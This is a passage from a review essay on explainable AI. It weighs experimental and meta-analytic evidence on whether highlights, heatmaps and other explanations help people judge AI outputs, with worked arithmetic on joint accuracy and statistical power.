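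Explanations have not clearly helped professionals make better decisions either. At Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) had fraud analysts review real transactions with the transaction data alone, with the data and the model's score, or with the data, the score and an explanation from LIME or a similar method. The explanations listed the features that had most influenced the score. Analysts were more accurate with an explanation than with the score alone, but they were most accurate, and slowest, when they had only the data. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the test under conditions closer to the analysts' ordinary work and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

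### Real and random heatmaps

If highlights help because of the information in them, false highlights should help less. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 people who guessed strangers' ages from photographs of their faces. An image-recognition network supplied its own guess. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network had been more accurate than earlier human guessers on half of them and less accurate on the other half.

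Some participants also saw a heatmap of the pixels that had most influenced the guess, made with integrated gradients. This method adds up how strongly each pixel affects the output as the image changes step by step from a blank to the full photograph. There were three versions of the heatmap. The real maps came from the network that had made the guess, and they mostly marked the eyes, the lines on the face and the area around the nose and mouth. The "spurious" maps came from another network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness revealed the age, so they often marked the background. The random maps were blobs near the edge of the picture, unrelated to any network.

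All three came with the same guesses, so any difference between these groups had to come from the maps. The average errors, in years, were as follows:

| What people saw | Average error |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and real map | 8.0 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 |

The network alone was off by 8.5 years. Seeing its guess helped people considerably, but adding a map made no significant further difference, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. Chu and colleagues measured behavioural trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's. Spurious or random maps did not significantly reduce this trust, even where the network's guess was poor.

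The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the real maps, so it does not show that random maps were exactly as good. The errors were in the order one would expect if the maps carried some useful information. With about 83 people in each group making ten guesses each, the experiment had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one year, but the gap between real and random maps was only 0.7 years, and the gap between real maps and no map was 0.4.

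Still, a simpler change did just as well. For another group, the screen showed no map but introduced the network as a teammate called Pat, with a picture, and added that Pat wasn't perfect. This group's average error was also 8.0 years, as was that of a group who saw the network's guess as a range of ages, which was wider when the network was less certain. A range is a kind of confidence score, so this agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding on reviews that simple information about certainty does at least as well as marks on the input.

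Participants' comments help explain why bad maps did so little damage. Some noticed that the marks were in absurd places; one called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another wrote that the program had done a poor job of recognising faces, but that its ages sounded mostly right, so they went along with it. Participants rated the real maps 5.4 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random ones 4.7. They were evidently judging the program by its guesses rather than by the maps.

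This is hard to reconcile with the idea of expectation mismatch, which predicts that odd highlights lower trust. One difference is that people cannot be sure of a stranger's age, so they have a reason to keep relying on a program even when its explanations look strange. The moderators in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment could rely on their own judgement of each tweet instead.

### What pooling the experiments adds

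Single experiments may be too small to detect a modest benefit, or may happen to use a task where highlights are no help. A meta-analysis tries to get round this by combining the results of many experiments. Since these measure performance in different ways, the analyst first converts each result to a common scale, usually Hedges' g:

g = J × (average with explanations − average without) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The analyst then averages the studies' results, and in the usual "random-effects" model weights each study by 1/(v + τ²), where v is the uncertainty in that study's result and τ² estimates how much the true effect varies between studies. Large studies get more weight, but when the true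 effect varies a lot, no single study dominates the average.

Schemmer and colleagues found nine papers they could combine. People who had an AI with explanations did better than people with no AI (g = 0.59). Their average gain over people who had only the AI's answer was 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the data were compatible with a small harm or a modest benefit.

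That second comparison includes only 11 results, and just three of them, all from Carton and colleagues, concern highlighted text. Each of those three was within 0.1 of zero. Bansal and colleagues' experiments are not included because Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation. Every assisted participant in those experiments saw a confidence score, so there was no group that used the AI without an explanation.

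In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed a broader set of studies, with 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They mainly compared the person and AI together with whichever of them did better alone. On average the pair did worse, with an effect size of −0.23. The average was −0.25 when people had explanations and −0.21 when they did not, but this difference was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

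Their evidence on this point is weaker than the number of results suggests. They compared the average result with explanations to the average result without, and most of these results come from different experiments with different tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tend to add explanations to tasks where cooperation is difficult anyway, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Their data also records only whether an explanation was given, so it doesn't separate highlights from written arguments or similar past cases.

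Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, avoids the first of these problems by using only experiments that compared groups on the same task. "XAI" is short for explainable AI. Haag pooled 27 papers, three times as many as Schemmer and colleagues, and compared AI with and without explanations across 7,706 participants. The average gain was g = 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16, which is some evidence of a tiny benefit. On Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, a gain of that size would be about half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero even in that experiment.

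Haag also rated how well each study guarded against bias, for instance by assigning people to groups at random and not dropping participants afterwards. The better the study, the smaller the benefit:

| Risk of bias | Average gain from explanations (g) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The figure for low-risk studies is not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is just short of statistical significance.

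Haag's results by type of explanation are slightly more favourable to highlights. Highlights belong to the group of explanations that report how much each feature of the input mattered. That group had a statistically significant average gain of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for explanations that show similar past cases and no gain for explanations of what would have changed the answer. However, the differences between the types could easily be due to chance. The group with highlights also includes bar charts and other displays for tables of numbers, so 0.11 isn't an estimate for coloured words or heatmaps alone.

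### Feedback and newer AI systems

An average near zero could mean that explanations never have much effect, or that they help in some conditions and do harm in others. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that people need feedback to benefit from explanations, because people who never find out whether they were right cannot learn which explanations accompany good advice. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included groups that learned the correct answer after each case.

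When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average effect of −0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, the average effect was 0.30. The interval for that average runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the effect could be zero or negative, and the average is based on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. When people had no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

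The idea is plausible, but the comparison is again between different experiments, and Berger and colleagues note that none of the 74 papers varied feedback by design. One of those papers, by Bansal and colleagues, is a particular problem. Its participants learned the correct answer every time, and all its groups with explanations beat both the AI and people alone. Results like these would raise the average for explanations with feedback, but the explanations were not the cause, because the group with only a confidence score did equally well. Berger and colleagues did check whether other features of the studies, such as the type of task, could account for their result, and its direction held each time. Only an experiment that gives some people feedback and withholds it from others, with and without highlights, could settle the question.

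The newest synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found and read the studies, and by October 2026 they had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, and the gain was larger where the AI gave an explanation.

This gain is over people with no AI, so it combines the value of the AI's output with the value of the explanation, as in the hotel-review experiments. It does not contradict the earlier analyses, which addressed a different question. The AIs that gave explanations may also have been more capable or had more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and say they cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. They also left out simple classifiers, where highlights are most common. The explanations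 in their data are probably mostly written ones, which raise separate questions.

None of these analyses compares the effect of highlights at different levels of AI accuracy. Haag considered accuracy and the validity of the explanations as possible influences, but too few papers reported usable details on either. The averages can therefore show that explanations of this kind usually add little to an AI's answer, but not whether they add less when the AI is already very good. They can also hide large effects in particular jobs. In a factory-inspection experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), for example, heatmaps cut the median error rate to a fifth of what it was with the AI's output alone.

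## The view that highlighting helps when people can check it

The factory inspectors whose median error rate fell to a fifth with heatmaps were looking for faults on circuit boards. The heatmap showed them where the suspected fault was, so they could check that spot themselves. Researchers who defend highlighting argue that it works in cases like this, where it shows people where to look and makes an output easier to check. They say most of the experiments that found no benefit used tasks in which highlights did neither.

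### What a highlight can settle

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) states this view in its most general form. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the AI's output is right. It limits the claim to decisions about single cases and accepts that other kinds of explanation may help engineers debug a model or regulators audit it.

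They illustrate the point with two programs that highlight text. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, one answers "Ulm" and highlights the phrase in an encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace. Anyone who trusts the article can confirm the answer by reading that phrase. The other program wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the passages that most influenced the label. The reviewer praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can discover this only by reading the rest of the review, which they would have had to do even without the highlights.

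Fok and Weld compare the useful cases to mathematical problems whose solutions take very long to find but are quick to check. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but you can check a route someone has drawn by following it to see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that there is a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

Many of the tasks in earlier experiments don't allow this kind of check. A highlight can't confirm that a defendant will reoffend, for example, because it hasn't happened yet. An AI can also give a believable reason for a wrong answer, as in the film review, or a bad reason for a right one. Someone who notices the bad reason may reject a correct output, and even if they don't, they still have to work out the answer from scratch.

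If this account is right, an explanation's faithfulness to the model hardly matters for a single decision. An explanation unrelated to how the model reached its answer is still useful if it proves the answer correct. A list of all the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check an output.

As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in only five, which came from mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks. All five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, including two from Bansal and colleagues, and in those three cases a confidence score alone was enough to achieve it.

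The split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and other people might have sorted them differently. The split would be more convincing if outsiders had rated each display before seeing its results. Only one of the five successes, the maze, used highlights, and most of the others used written rationales.

### Weighing the cost of a check

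The maze result comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), in which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested a closely related theory. They argue that over-reliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of getting the answer right, usually unconsciously, and accept the output if checking isn't worth it. In most earlier experiments, using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so it gave people no new reason to check. The theory predicts that highlights will reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the highlights are easy to follow.

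Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. In pilot studies, people working without the AI averaged 83.5 per cent. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

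Highlights made no clear difference in small mazes of 10 by 10 cells. They reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50, and also appeared to raise accuracy there. The researchers had expected highlights to reduce over-reliance in the medium-sized mazes too, but did not find this.

The comparison with written directions ("left, left, up") is more telling, because the directions gave the same information as the highlights but took more effort to use. People who had to trace the route from the words over-relied more than people who saw it in colour, and about as much as people who had no explanation. Another version made errors even easier to spot by changing the colour of the route after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

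Among 114 people working on the largest mazes, over-reliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people put a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results show that checkable highlights can work, but not how often real systems can produce them. The researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault. Highlights from LIME may not reveal an error, because a classifier can mislabel a review even when the highlighted words look sensible.

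The theory explains why highlights failed to help in some earlier experiments. Reading a tweet takes a few seconds, so judging whether it is offensive is easy, like solving a 10 by 10 maze, and colouring four words saves almost no effort. The theory doesn't explain Papenmeier and colleagues' finding that highlights lowered reported trust.

### What the theory predicts for an accurate system

Vasconcelos and colleagues present their theory in words, but a simple version in symbols shows what it implies when the AI is already accurate. Let p be the chance that the AI is right and h the chance that an unaided person is right. A correct answer is worth V, solving the case alone takes effort worth s, and checking the AI's output takes effort worth c. Someone who accepts every output can expect to gain pV. Someone who checks every output, and solves the case alone whenever the check exposes an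 error, can expect

pV + (1 − p)(hV − s) − c.

Checking is therefore worthwhile only if c is less than (1 − p)(hV − s), a limit that shrinks towards zero as the AI's accuracy, p, rises. Suppose a correct maze earns 50 cents (V), an unaided person is right 83.5 per cent of the time (h), and solving a maze takes effort worth 10 cents (s). If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a check is worth up to about 6 cents of effort. At 97 per cent, the limit is about 1 cent. People may therefore find a highlight too much trouble to use with an accurate AI, even if they would use it with a less accurate one.

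High stakes, by contrast, make checking more worthwhile. If a correct answer is worth 50 dollars, checking the system that is 97 per cent accurate is worth more than a dollar of effort. On this theory, highlights on an accurate system should be useful mainly when the stakes are high and the highlights make mistakes quick to spot.

Fok and Weld add that when the AI is much better than the person, even a useless explanation can raise their joint accuracy, simply by leading the person to accept more outputs. They think it naive to call this oversight, and ask whether such an AI should just work alone. In their example, the person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 99.999 per cent. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would therefore judge reliance by what the person could reasonably expect beforehand rather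 than by the outcome, and they call this "strategy-graded" reliance.

People often overrule accurate systems, and a highlight that lets them quickly confirm a correct output could prevent that. The formula leaves out this possible benefit because it is based on the assumption that people who don't check an output will accept it.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

This is largely what happened in the factory. Julian Senoner and colleagues, in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland 35 minutes to sort pictures of 200 circuit boards into sound and defective. The AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Everyone could compare the board with a picture of a faultless one. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where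 the two seemed to differ. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience.

In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap. Only 14 per cent of the images in each experiment showed a defect or lesion, so someone who passed everything would have been right 86 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty cases that people caught and the share of sound cases that they passed. These were the results, in per cent:

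| Who decided | Balanced accuracy | Defects or lesions found | Correct outputs followed | Wrong outputs overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory AI alone | 95.6 | 92.9 | – | – |
| Workers with score | 88.6 | 82.0 | 93.5 | 86.4 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 96.3 | 93.0 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| X-ray AI alone | 82.2 | 71.4 | – | – |
| Radiologists with score | 79.1 | 90.4 | 72.4 | 57.7 |
| Radiologists with score and heatmap | 83.8 | 90.4 | 82.1 | 50.8 |

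Judging by the percentages, workers who saw only the score got about 13 of the 200 boards wrong, while the AI got five wrong. Nearly all of the workers' errors came from overruling a correct output. They passed about five of the 28 defective boards on average, and the AI had flagged at least three of those. A low score meant that there was probably a fault somewhere on the board, but the workers spent only about five seconds on each picture and may not have found it.

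Workers with heatmaps made about three mistakes, because they overruled only about three correct outputs instead of 13. They were no slower. Their balanced accuracy was slightly higher than that of the AI alone, at 96.3 per cent against 95.6, and 73 per cent of them beat it. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot strictly establish complementary performance, but the poor results with the score alone make it likely.

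One way to check whether people were only deferring more is to subtract the share of wrong outputs they accepted from the share of correct outputs they accepted. If people accept more of everything, both shares rise and the gap between them need not grow. In the factory, the gap grew from 79.9 to 95.5 percentage points, so the workers had become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The change on wrong outputs was measured on only five boards per worker.

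For the radiologists, the gap rose only from 30.1 to 32.9 points. With heatmaps, they accepted more correct outputs but also more wrong ones, so most of their improvement seems to come from deferring to the AI more. This helped because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, and radiologists who saw only a score overruled it on more than a quarter of those 45.

The radiologists with heatmaps beat the AI on balanced accuracy, but they made about ten mistakes in 50 X-rays, compared with the AI's five. Most of their mistakes were false alarms. They found about six of the seven lesions, while the AI found five, and Senoner and colleagues point out that missing a lesion is worse than sending a healthy patient for another scan. But the radiologists without heatmaps found just as many lesions, so the heatmaps only reduced the false alarms, from about 14 to 10.

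Heatmaps may have helped more in the factory because workers could check them. A worker could compare the marked spot with the same spot on a faultless board, and a missing component would be obvious. A shadow on an X-ray is open to interpretation even when a heatmap marks it. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained crowd workers, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for experienced staff, which suggests that the comparison took little expertise.

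Participants in both experiments were not told how accurate the AI was. If the factory workers had known that the AI was right on 195 boards out of 200, they might have overruled it less often even without a heatmap. The factory experiment is therefore strong evidence that heatmaps work better than a score alone, but it does not show that they work better than a score with an accuracy figure.

### Brain scans and the cost of ignoring good advice

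Doctors' performance may also suffer more from ignoring good advice than from following bad advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull. Each participant assessed the same 50 patients in three sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with its prediction and annotations on the scan. Annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, especially on the more difficult cases with bleeding.

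*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes the version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI's advice was right in 80 per cent of cases. When it was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A doctor who would be right on 80 per cent of such cases unaided would then be right on about 88 per cent.

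As in the hotel-review experiments, this comparison with unaided work includes the value of the advice itself, so Gaube and colleagues' finding on under-reliance is more relevant to highlighting. Annotations did not significantly shorten reading time compared with working unaided, which counts somewhat against the idea that they make checking easier, although people may have used the time they saved to check more carefully.

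Under-reliance was bound to cause much of the harm in this study, because the AI's advice was right in 40 of 50 cases, giving doctors 40 chances to reject good advice and only 10 to accept bad advice. This imbalance grows as the AI becomes more accurate, so highlights can achieve more by persuading people to accept correct outputs. *Calibrating Reliance* found a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, where ignoring the AI was both more common and more harmful than following it when it was wrong.

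Other medical studies found that explanations made wrong advice harder to resist. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians performed best, and were better at resisting incorrect advice, when they saw the prediction without an explanation. People relied on the AI more often when they saw the explanation before forming their own view. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports a similar concern from a study in *Radiology*, that doctors may rely too much on an AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray. Pointing to a specific area makes the advice easier to check but can also make it more persuasive.

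Two eye-tracking studies examined more directly whether doctors use explanations to check advice. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, people reading chest X-rays looked back and forth between the AI's output and the image more often when the AI was wrong, especially when they had explanations designed for checking. They were also less likely to accept a wrong output without verifying it. The evidence that they ultimately rejected more wrong outputs was weaker.

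The other study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, observed 19 intensive-care doctors making prescription decisions in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not pay noticeably more attention to any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. Fok and Weld's account could explain the difference, because a reader can compare a claim about an X-ray with the image itself, whereas the right prescription is much harder to check on the spot. But the study had only 19 doctors and a very different task, so other reasons are just as possible.

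### Highlighted answers from a language model

Checking has become more common now that people use language models, which produce long answers with errors that are easy to miss. In *HoT* (short for "highlighted chain of thought"), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested a form of highlighting meant to make checking quicker. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes out its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. Matching tags appear in the same colour, so the user can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

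Unlike LIME or Grad-CAM, the model writes these marks as part of its answer, and they may not reflect how it reached that answer.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic problems and reading-comprehension questions were correct. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each, and saw either only highlighted answers or only the same kind of answers with the highlights removed. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. The results were as follows:

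| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 47.26 | 62.38 |
| Correct answers judged correctly (%) | 84.48 | 78.82 |
| Wrong answers judged correctly (%) | 54.83 | 72.21 |

Students with highlights took 24 per cent less time and accepted slightly more of the correct answers, but they also accepted 45 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 28 per cent without highlights. The gap between the shares of correct and wrong answers they accepted was 39.3 percentage points with highlights and 51.0 without. Highlights made students more accepting and worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, the opposite of what happened in the factory.

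The gain of 5.7 points on correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the loss of 17.4 points on wrong answers probably is not. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published spread of scores gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way for correct answers and 13 for wrong ones.

A likely reason is that the colours made only part of the answer easy to check. In an invented example, Ann has 12 apples and gives away 5, and the answer reads "12 − 5 = 8". The colours show at a glance that the 12 and the 5 match the question, but the mistake is in the subtraction, which has no colour. Students may have taken the matching colours as a sign that the answer had already been checked. Marks that confirm the easy part of an answer can draw attention away from the mistake.

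Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help in ordinary use, because language models are right far more than half the time. By their figures, highlights improve people's overall accuracy when the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, people would judge about 83 per cent of its answers correctly with highlights and 78 per cent without. But someone who accepted every answer without checking would be right 95 per cent of the time. The main reason to check such a model is therefore to catch its few mistakes, and the students caught fewer of those with highlights.

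## How much an explanation can add to an accurate system

A program that is nearly always right makes few mistakes for an explanation to expose. Where experiments found no benefit from highlights, the system's accuracy may therefore be more responsible than the highlights, because it left little room for improvement. This is true of some of the experiments but not others, and simple arithmetic helps to tell them apart.

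### Joint accuracy

Let a be the AI's accuracy. Let c be the chance that the person's final answer is right when the AI is right, and r the chance that it is right when the AI is wrong. The accuracy of the person and the AI together is then

joint accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × r.

If there are only two possible answers, c is the share of correct outputs that the person follows and r is the share of the AI's mistakes that the person catches.

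Suppose a moderation program labels 1,000 posts with 97 per cent accuracy, so 30 labels are wrong. A moderator who catches 30 per cent of the mistakes corrects nine labels. If highlights raise that share to 60 per cent, the moderator corrects 18, and the joint accuracy of the program and moderator rises by 0.9 percentage points. But if the highlights also lead the moderator to overrule one more in every hundred correct labels, the moderator introduces about ten new mistakes, which cancel the gain.

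If the program's accuracy were 0.84, as in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, it would get 160 labels wrong. The same improvement would correct 48 more labels and add 4.8 points. The value of c would have to fall by almost six points to cancel that gain.

When an explanation raises r and lowers c, joint accuracy improves only if the rise is more than a/(1 − a) times the fall. That ratio is about 5 at an accuracy of 0.84, 32 at 0.97 and 99 at 0.99. The same ratio determines whether a person with the AI is more accurate than the AI alone. A moderator who catches 30 per cent of the 0.97 program's mistakes is more accurate than the program alone only if they overrule fewer than 1 per cent of its correct labels.

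Raising c can add much more if people have been rejecting good advice, as the factory workers without heatmaps did. By the formula, following more correct outputs added about 5 points to the workers' joint accuracy, while catching more of the AI's mistakes added less than 0.3 points. There is little left to gain where people already follow an accurate system.

### How many people an experiment would need

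An improvement of 0.9 points is hard to detect because people differ from one another by much more than that. In the beer-review task, the standard deviation of individual scores was 5 to 6 points in Bansal and colleagues' data. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation and d is the difference to be detected. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With s = 5 and d = 0.9, each group needs about 480 people. With d = 4.8, 17 are enough.

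An experiment with groups of 100, the size Bansal and colleagues used, can reliably detect a difference of about 2 percentage points in overall accuracy. If the AI is 97 per cent accurate, highlights would have to raise the share of its mistakes that people catch from 30 to 96 per cent to produce a gain that large. An experiment of this size could therefore find no change in overall accuracy even if highlights doubled the share of mistakes people caught. These numbers are rough, since scores might vary less if everyone mostly followed a very accurate AI, which would make smaller gains detectable.

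Researchers could instead count how many of the AI's mistakes people catch. About 40 people per group would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent, even if each person saw only one mistake, but the mistakes would have to vary for the result to apply widely. A program with 0.97 accuracy makes fewer than one mistake in 15 cases on average. Researchers can add more mistakes to the set, but participants would then no longer be using an accurate system, which may change their trust in it.

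### When the AI does better alone

Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, and find that in every one the AI would have done better without the person. For a quiz game, they report only that the AI outperformed top players. These are the figures for the other seven, with the share of the gap between the person and the AI that assistance closed:

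| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, first study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Fake hotel reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Income above or below a threshold | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Loan defaults (scaled score) | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 68% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen (ranking score) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
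| Nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

The first hotel-review study, by Lai and Tan, supports Fok and Weld's point that even a useless explanation can help when the AI is much better than the person. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed the study's data, comparing people who saw only the AI's label with people who also saw an explanation. Highlights from LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights don't indicate which labels are right, so most of the benefit probably came from making people more willing to accept the AI's label.

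Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that people who saw the label and the AI's accuracy outperformed those who saw the label and a heatmap. The researchers also calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could do by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's in each case. For the hotel reviews, choosing ideally was barely better than always accepting the AI's answer, so even a perfect explanation could hardly have produced complementary performance.

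On the law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the ideal decision-maker did much better than the participants, yet explanations brought them no closer to it. Participants accepted the AI's answer somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from misjudging which questions to accept it on. The explanations' failure on this task therefore cannot be due to a lack of room for improvement. The calculation probably exaggerates that room somewhat, because it treats the ideal decision-maker as knowing the outcome of each distinct case, but the team reached the same conclusion with a more cautious method.

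*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes another task in which explanations had plenty of room to improve accuracy. Participants were 37.0 per cent accurate alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. The published test statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

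Explanations can fail to help even when there is room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman start from the mathematical result that an ideal reasoner who has the input and the output learns nothing new from an explanation, because a program computes the explanation from those two things. Real people can still benefit, because a highlight may help them notice something they would have missed in the text. But in the beer and book reviews, the highlights contained almost no information about the correct label beyond what people's own answers provided. On this analysis, Bansal and colleagues could have predicted their null result from a pilot study without explanations.

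### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

Catching a mistake also requires the person to know better than the AI in that case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that people often did not. Their 72 participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. They answered first, saw information from the AI and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. On the cases in the experiment, people were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent.

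Some participants also saw the AI's confidence score. They rightly switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, but their final answers were no more accurate. The cases in which the AI was unsure were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so those who correctly distrusted an uncertain output usually had no better answer.

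To give some participants an advantage over the AI, the researchers told them the person's marital status, the most informative fact, and withheld it from the AI. This made no significant difference. But the advantage was tiny, since the AI's accuracy on its full test set was 83 per cent without that fact and 84 per cent with it. A doctor who can examine a patient may have much more information that the AI lacks.

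The evidence for the paper's better-known finding, that explanations had no effect on trust, is much weaker. It comes from a second experiment in which only nine people saw explanations, which were bar charts showing how much each fact had counted. The comparison groups were small and came from the first experiment, so even a fairly large effect could have gone undetected.

### Accurate and inaccurate ratings of job applicants

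Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, compared the effect of explanations on accurate and inaccurate outputs. Their 218 participants, about 40 per cent of whom had experience as recruiters, rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. For each applicant, participants saw a CV and a suitability rating from an algorithm. The algorithm's rating was accurate for three applicants, judged against the assessments of six graduate students in occupational psychology, and 40 per cent too low for the other three. Participants saw the accurate and inaccurate ratings in separate blocks, in random order.

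Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and work experience, had raised or lowered the rating. Like highlights, these charts showed which parts of the input had counted, though they marked nothing in the CV itself. When the rating was too low, the bars were also too negative, so a careful reader could have found the error. For example, one chart showed an applicant's English lowering the rating, although the CV described it as fluent.

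On average, participants' ratings differed from the algorithm's by 15 points when the algorithm was accurate and by 27 when it was not, so they noticed the inaccurate ratings. Explanations made no significant difference to how closely people followed accurate ratings, but people who had an explanation stayed closer to inaccurate ones. This effect, found in an exploratory analysis, was modest and accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation between people.

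The charts also raised people's average rating of how well they understood the algorithm from 2.6 to 3.0 out of 5, but did not make the faults more obvious. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an explanation may be convincing. By the joint-accuracy formula, neither this harm nor a benefit would change joint accuracy much if the system were very accurate. If an explanation halved the share of mistakes that people caught, from 30 to 15 per cent, joint accuracy with a 0.97 system would fall by less than half a percentage point.

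Unlike Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, the study also measured expectation mismatch directly. After each applicant, participants rated how closely the algorithm's value matched what they had expected. They found inaccurate outputs less expected, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole fall in stated trust. Explanations, however, did not significantly change how unexpected the outputs seemed. This supports the idea that surprising outputs reduce trust, but not the idea that explanations reduce trust by adding surprises of their own. The support is limited because participants rated trust and surprise at the same time, and the researchers gave surprise its central role only after registering their original plan.

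Half of the outputs were wrong, and participants who had just seen the three accurate ones rated the algorithm's accuracy at only 2.7 out of 5. The finding therefore applies to accurate outputs from a system that people had little reason to think was accurate.

### A benefit in a mushroom game

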